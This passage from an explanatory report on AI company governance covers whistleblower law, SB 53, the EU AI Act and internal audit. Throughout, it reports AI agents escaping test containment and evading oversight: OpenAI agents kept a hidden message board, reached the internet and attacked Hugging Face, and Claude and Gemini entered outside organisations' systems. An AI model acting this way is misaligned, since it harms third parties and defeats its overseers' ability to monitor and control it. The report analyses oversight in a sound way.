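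Defences against distillation need a similar exception. An outside safety researcher who sends a model 100,000 test questions may look much like a company trying to copy it, and hiding the model's reasoning makes it harder for the researcher to check why it misbehaved. Developers could give registered researchers higher query limits and access to the full reasoning if they agree not to use the results to train competing models. This would expose some valuable material, but to far fewer people than an ordinary release does.

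## Staff as a check on management

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, in addition to imposing confidentiality terms. Those who refused risked losing pay they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report by Kelsey Piper that Willison (2024) quotes. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity.

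Vested equity is equity that an employee has worked long enough to own. For many people at OpenAI, it was probably worth millions of dollars. An engineer with $3 million of vested equity would have risked all of it by publicly calling a model unsafe. The secrecy also meant that outsiders who heard little criticism from former employees could not tell whether those employees were satisfied or bound by contract.

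According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. In his apology, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The lack of enforcement is a weak defence, because the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet without being carried out.

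On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). The release did not apply where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Those released could now criticise the company but still had to protect its confidential information.

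The following month, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI. They thought existing whistleblower protection was inadequate (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). It mainly covers people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI researchers who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI.

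### What SB 53 protects

California met some of these demands in 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Its whistleblower rules add to section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as California's general whistleblowing law. An employee of an AI developer may therefore have three routes:

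| | Disclosure under SB 53 | Anonymous internal channel under SB 53 | General law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The same employees, at large developers | Any employee |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The same | A violation of the law |
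| What they must believe | They have reasonable cause | They act in good faith | They have reasonable cause |
| Who receives it | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The company | A government or law enforcement agency, or a manager |

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the developer may not retaliate for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

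A company that receives an anonymous report must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response, and must give its officers and directors a quarterly summary, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Directors therefore learn of a complaint even if the chief executive would rather they did not. However, the law does not require the company to agree with the employee or stop any work, and its deadlines are long. In 2026, only two weeks passed between the alert at OpenAI on 27 June and the main attack on Hugging Face.

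Company policies can be quicker, as with Anthropic's rule that a director receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, although contractors label data and test models for several developers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law also limits which employees and harms it covers. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents is covered only by the general law. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist, posts on social media or tells an outside evaluator.

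Suppose one of OpenAI's on-call responders had wanted to report the agents' hidden message board on 27 June. SB 53 probably covered the responder, because the job included responding to incidents. But the responder would have needed reasonable cause to think the agents posed a specific danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a message board on an internal server is weak evidence of that. The general law would have protected the responder only if they reasonably believed that somebody had broken a law. Early warnings are usually ambiguous, so employees who raise them have less legal protection than employees who report an obvious danger.

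### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

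OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. If the researchers carelessly passed on trade secrets, any employer might have dismissed them. But evaluators like METR are not among the recipients that SB 53 lists, so an employee who tells them more than management likes may have little legal protection.

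The three sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups only after they had lost their jobs. They feared that the way OpenAI had presented their dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies on its first day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the letter asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

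The letter put little pressure on management, despite its impressive number of signatories. Amodei signed it himself, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a statement OpenAI published in support. The signatories did not threaten to refuse any work, and they asked for the means to slow down later rather than for a slowdown. The letter is better evidence that staff and executives agree about a collective problem than that staff can restrain executives.

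### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On leaving, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his account, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be as careful. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

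Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity there would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of promoting Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would later start skipping steps in its oversight. SB 53 would not have helped him much, because he was predicting the effect of incentives rather than reporting a specific danger.

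Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but judged the risk from current models to be low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

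Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. It also pointed to its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The policy was not the company's best evidence, because Anthropic had seven months earlier dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

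David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, made a more specific criticism. In an essay published on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and relied on fixing safeguards after problems appeared. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training in August, but only after its models had attacked another company, which is the pattern Robinson criticised.

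### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to Mills (2026), who drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

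The two dozen anonymous sources show that insiders had opinions about models that no outsider could test, but they cannot establish what proportion of several thousand employees share these doubts. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model six days after the report, but no public evidence shows whether staff pressure contributed.

### Why staff can matter more than a veto

Engineers usually notice a problem first, and a committee can stop it only if it hears about it. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet, almost two months before the company understood what had happened.

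Suppose ten engineers notice the same fault, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it to a director. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a colleague's dismissal halves each engineer's chance of reporting, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If need-to-know rules instead limit the project to three engineers, each still with a 10% chance of reporting, it falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These figures are rough because real colleagues influence one another, but they show how secrecy and fear can weaken a safety committee even when its formal powers stay the same.

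Staff are also hard to replace. Management can find another director within weeks, but rebuilding a team that knows how to train a frontier model takes much longer. This is why OpenAI's staff could force the board to reinstate Sam Altman as CEO in 2023.

This advantage may not last. If a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the company would depend much less on staff who might refuse to work, just when the risk is most serious under its own policy.

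### Why staff are an unreliable check

The employees who know most about a model have often been at the company longest and own the most equity. They lose money if a warning delays a release or a share sale. OpenAI's old exit agreement made this worse, but ordinary share ownership also discourages warnings, without any threat from the company. Coxon could leave Anthropic at relatively little financial cost because he had only just joined.

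Employees also disagree about what safety requires. Hubinger and Coxon hold similar views of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about working at Anthropic. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a chief executive rather than restrain him. Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares, but having a vote does not determine which side they will take.

Staff who resign lose their access to information and their say in decisions, and their teams may be dissolved. The Next Web lists several cases at OpenAI. The company had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. It also dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage resigned. But leaders may resign because they have already lost influence. Leike complained when he left that safety had "taken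 a backseat to shiny products", so staying might not have saved his team.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that he had long played down warnings through "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. Employees who conclude that they can do the most good by keeping a well-paid and interesting job should at least consider whether they are making the same mistake.

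Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. If so, one more conscientious employee will not change much, while an independent evaluator can put pressure on all of them. But evaluators depend on the access companies give them, and OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the July attack.

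The case for staying is that the company will build the model anyway, and that replacements may worry less. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", even though it had no plan for making superintelligence safe, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Some jobs also carry power over decisions. Under OpenAI's August rule, the people who receive an alert can pause a training run within minutes, so it would be bad if all the most careful ones resigned.

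Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for researchers who mainly make models more capable, because their absence slows the work without removing a safeguard, than for people who can stop a test or whose objections still change decisions. It also matters where people go. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built its strongest competitor, which added to the race that Coxon and Benton describe. Christiano, by contrast, returned to OpenAI with a vote on the committee that can halt a release.

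## Laws and auditors that hold companies to their own rules

An employee can warn managers that they are breaking the company's safety policy but cannot force them to follow it. Under SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own published rules since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers and allows much larger fines.

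### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious incidents. Large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a lab with a high-revenue parent company counts as large even if it earns little itself.

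A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- capability thresholds, and safeguards for models that reach them;
- reviewing the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
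- responding to incidents;
- internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes.

The law lists the subjects a developer must address but mostly lets the developer decide how to address them. A developer that described a plan to use outside evaluators only occasionally would probably comply. A stricter draft from mid-2025, summarised in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, required annual audits by independent third parties, which the final law does not.

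Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and it can take effect before the public sees it. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.

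Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

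The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met that last definition. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company. Any report was due by 4 August if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when staff realised whose models were responsible, but by 12 July, while the attack was under way, if the alert on 27 June counts as discovery. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

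A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its safety work faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. That sum is trivial for OpenAI or Google, so the law depends heavily on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

### Federal attempts to replace state law

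In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but did not pass one, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. No court seems to have blocked SB 53.

Congress could still pass a law that pre-empts SB 53, which also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and two members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft bill. OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the substance of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Congress does not seem to have passed any such law by early December.

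Other states may go further than California. Illinois legislators unanimously passed an audit requirement for frontier AI in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the code's safety chapter.

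The chapter is more specific than SB 53 about who does what. A company must give someone responsibility for each of four tasks:

- overseeing risk, which usually falls to a committee of the board;
- managing particular risks, which falls to executives and the staff under them;
- supporting and monitoring those managers, for example through a chief risk officer;
- assuring the board that the whole process works, for example through an internal auditor.

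It must also give these people enough staff, money and information. A company that followed this part of the code carefully would have been unlikely to end up in OpenAI's position on 27 June, when it was unclear who could stop a test.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The EU insists that these powers are sufficient, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), but the Commission has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

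| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Full version to the Commission's AI Office; summary for the public |
| Changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Send to the AI Office within five business days |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

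For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can seek for a single violation.

### The EU's first cases

The Commission's first cases are likely to concern models that escaped from tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes Anthropic's incidents to a vendor's faulty configuration, whereas OpenAI's models found and exploited unknown flaws in the system meant to contain them.

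Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

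Bloomberg reported that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident at Google, whose Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test.

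The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches another company's servers counts as real-world testing, and the developers could answer that they never meant to test anything on those servers. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

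SB 53 has no such gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model. California therefore has clearer authority over testing than the EU does, but only the EU's penalties are large enough to matter to a big company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the release broke SB 53 because OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI denied this.

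The disagreement is over the phrase "in conjunction with." OpenAI had promised safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. But its description of the danger referred to such a model "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could work alone for long enough.

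The wording was unclear well before this release. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework listed the safeguards for High cyber capability and marked this one "probably". California does not seem to have brought a case over the release, so no court has had to choose between the two readings. If OpenAI's reading was reasonable, any company that words a safety promise loosely can now face a legal dispute over it.

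### Two frameworks at OpenAI

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary required under the EU's code. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework in force as company policy. Anthropic had made a similar separation in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy.

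| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No rule to halt; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" outside testers if it thinks a release warrants this and it is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
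| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient, then advises management | Advises on whether risks are acceptable and may propose amendments |
| Internal deployment | Covers agents much more capable than earlier ones; Critical models need safeguards during development | Covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |

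The difference in the first row matters most in practice. The new framework's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical in the old one. When OpenAI could not rule out in August that Astra had reached that level, the document that California can enforce contained no instruction to halt.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down" and says it casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to everything it leaves out. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but lets the company decide most of what goes into it, so every extra promise adds legal risk. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave OpenAI's lawyers a concrete reason to prefer fewer promises. The new framework omits the disputed safeguard, so the same claim would be harder to make again. However, OpenAI has not linked the new framework to the dispute, and it needed a document for the EU in any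 case.

OpenAI had already responded that the Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Companies often have internal standards stricter than the legal minimum, and they would probably write fewer of them if each one automatically became enforceable. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this defence. In August it paused some work on Astra, citing a threshold in the framework it had supposedly downgraded.

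The new framework is also broader in some respects. Like SB 53, it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes a plan for identifying and reporting incidents, and it covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no thresholds for it.

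The older document was also less firm than the comparison implies. It promised outside testing only when OpenAI thought a release warranted it and suitable testers were available. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the document requires and which it only encourages or allows, and concluded that it does not guarantee any mitigation.

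SB 53 may still give the Preparedness Framework some legal force. The law forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the framework it has designated. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the Attorney General could sue. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest disagreement about wording would probably not violate it.

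The critics are therefore right about the incentive, though there is little evidence so far that OpenAI has abandoned what it left out. Legislators could weaken the incentive by specifying more of what a company's legal document must contain. If the law required every large developer to state when it would stop training and who would decide, a company would gain nothing by leaving this out.

### Three lines of defence

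Enforcing a framework also requires somebody to check whether the company follows it. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies to AI developers a model that banks and other large companies use to divide this work. The first line is the people who build and run the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board instead of to management.

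At OpenAI, the team running the cybersecurity tests belonged to the first line, and the Safety Advisory Group and other safety staff belonged to the second. OpenAI's published frameworks do not describe a third line for safety decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions "legal and compliance reviews" and outside audits of information security, but no auditor who checks whether managers followed the safety process. For EU purposes, it assigns oversight of risk to the board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary that may have little real authority over a training run in California.

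In a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that auditors could find safeguards that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and help outside assessors find what they need. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an auditor raises the probability that the board knows enough to decide without relying on the manager whose proposal it is judging. Schuett does not claim that an internal audit function would be enough. An auditor may lack the technical skill to recognise a problem, and a determined chief executive can keep the audit team short of staff.

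Fan and Nguyen want to strengthen the board itself by amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee of directors. They think the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are full of conflicts of interest. A legal requirement would not depend on a founder's goodwill, and it would stop a company from abolishing its committee when it became inconvenient. But OpenAI already had such a committee in July 2026. Directors who meet occasionally and read what managers send them are unlikely to discover that a test is going wrong, so a mandatory committee would need its own auditors. The law would also have to cover more than start-ups to reach Google and Meta.

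### What an auditor could have seen

Boards normally receive summaries. A summary of OpenAI's server crash on 4 July might have accurately stated that staff had found an intruder, fixed the weaknesses and restored the service. An auditor with access to the original records could have compared the crash with the alert of 27 June and asked whether the same agents were responsible.

An auditor would have had plenty of evidence to find. Not For Private Gain reports that agents had been using the hidden message board since 12 May and that they eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI wiped the board as a side effect of rebuilding the server, but an auditor might have insisted on keeping a copy. Checking which tests OpenAI was monitoring would also have revealed that its system for reading models' reasoning was not running on these ones. However, an auditor might have missed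 all this, because they would have had to choose these tests from among many others.

Audits are better suited to faults that last. The 11-month lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters affected about 12 million exchanges a month, if the traffic was steady. If an auditor had tested every quarter whether the filters were running for each group of users, the fault would have lasted at most three months and affected up to about 36 million exchanges instead of 133 million. The board could not have learned of the fault from a report that described the filters as working.

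Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports might not have found it either. The reviewers assess the company's argument and evidence, but they start from a document its managers wrote. They could ask whether the filters covered contractors, but would need access to the systems to check the answer.

A quarterly audit would have been too slow for the July incident, because only two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the main attack. Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would place evaluators inside the labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day could have seen the alert within hours and asked why the test was continuing.

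The effect would have depended on the evaluator's powers. An evaluator who could only write to a regulator would have had two weeks to persuade officials that a message board on an internal server was an emergency. A right to freeze a test for 48 hours while others investigated would have been more useful. It would also be less drastic than a veto over training, and a mistaken freeze would delay the company by two days.

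### Time, secrecy and independence

Outside review slows releases if the company has to wait for it. Anthropic does not have to wait for its reviewers. If OpenAI had been required to wait for a 30-day review of Astra, starting when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the release would have been delayed four weeks, from 3 September to 1 October. Evaluators who had followed the tests since August could have finished sooner, which is a good reason to place them inside the company.

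Evaluators would also learn a company's secrets, because they need to know how a model works and where its safeguards are weak. Need-to-know rules protect exactly this information. An evaluator who moved from one lab to another could carry methods between competitors without copying a file. To limit this risk, a company could let evaluators inspect sensitive material only on its own computers, and the law could bar them from working for a competitor for some months afterwards.

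A law specifying what evaluators may see would also help prevent disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, because staff would not have to guess how much they could share.

Who employs the evaluators also matters. A company can dismiss its internal auditor, and an outside firm may soften its criticism to win the next contract. Government evaluators have less to fear from the company, but qualified people are scarce, and governments would have to compete with AI developers' salaries to hire them. Government evaluators may also come to share the assumptions of company staff they work beside for years. American bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks, have the same problem. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems and would arrive knowing another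 company's secrets.
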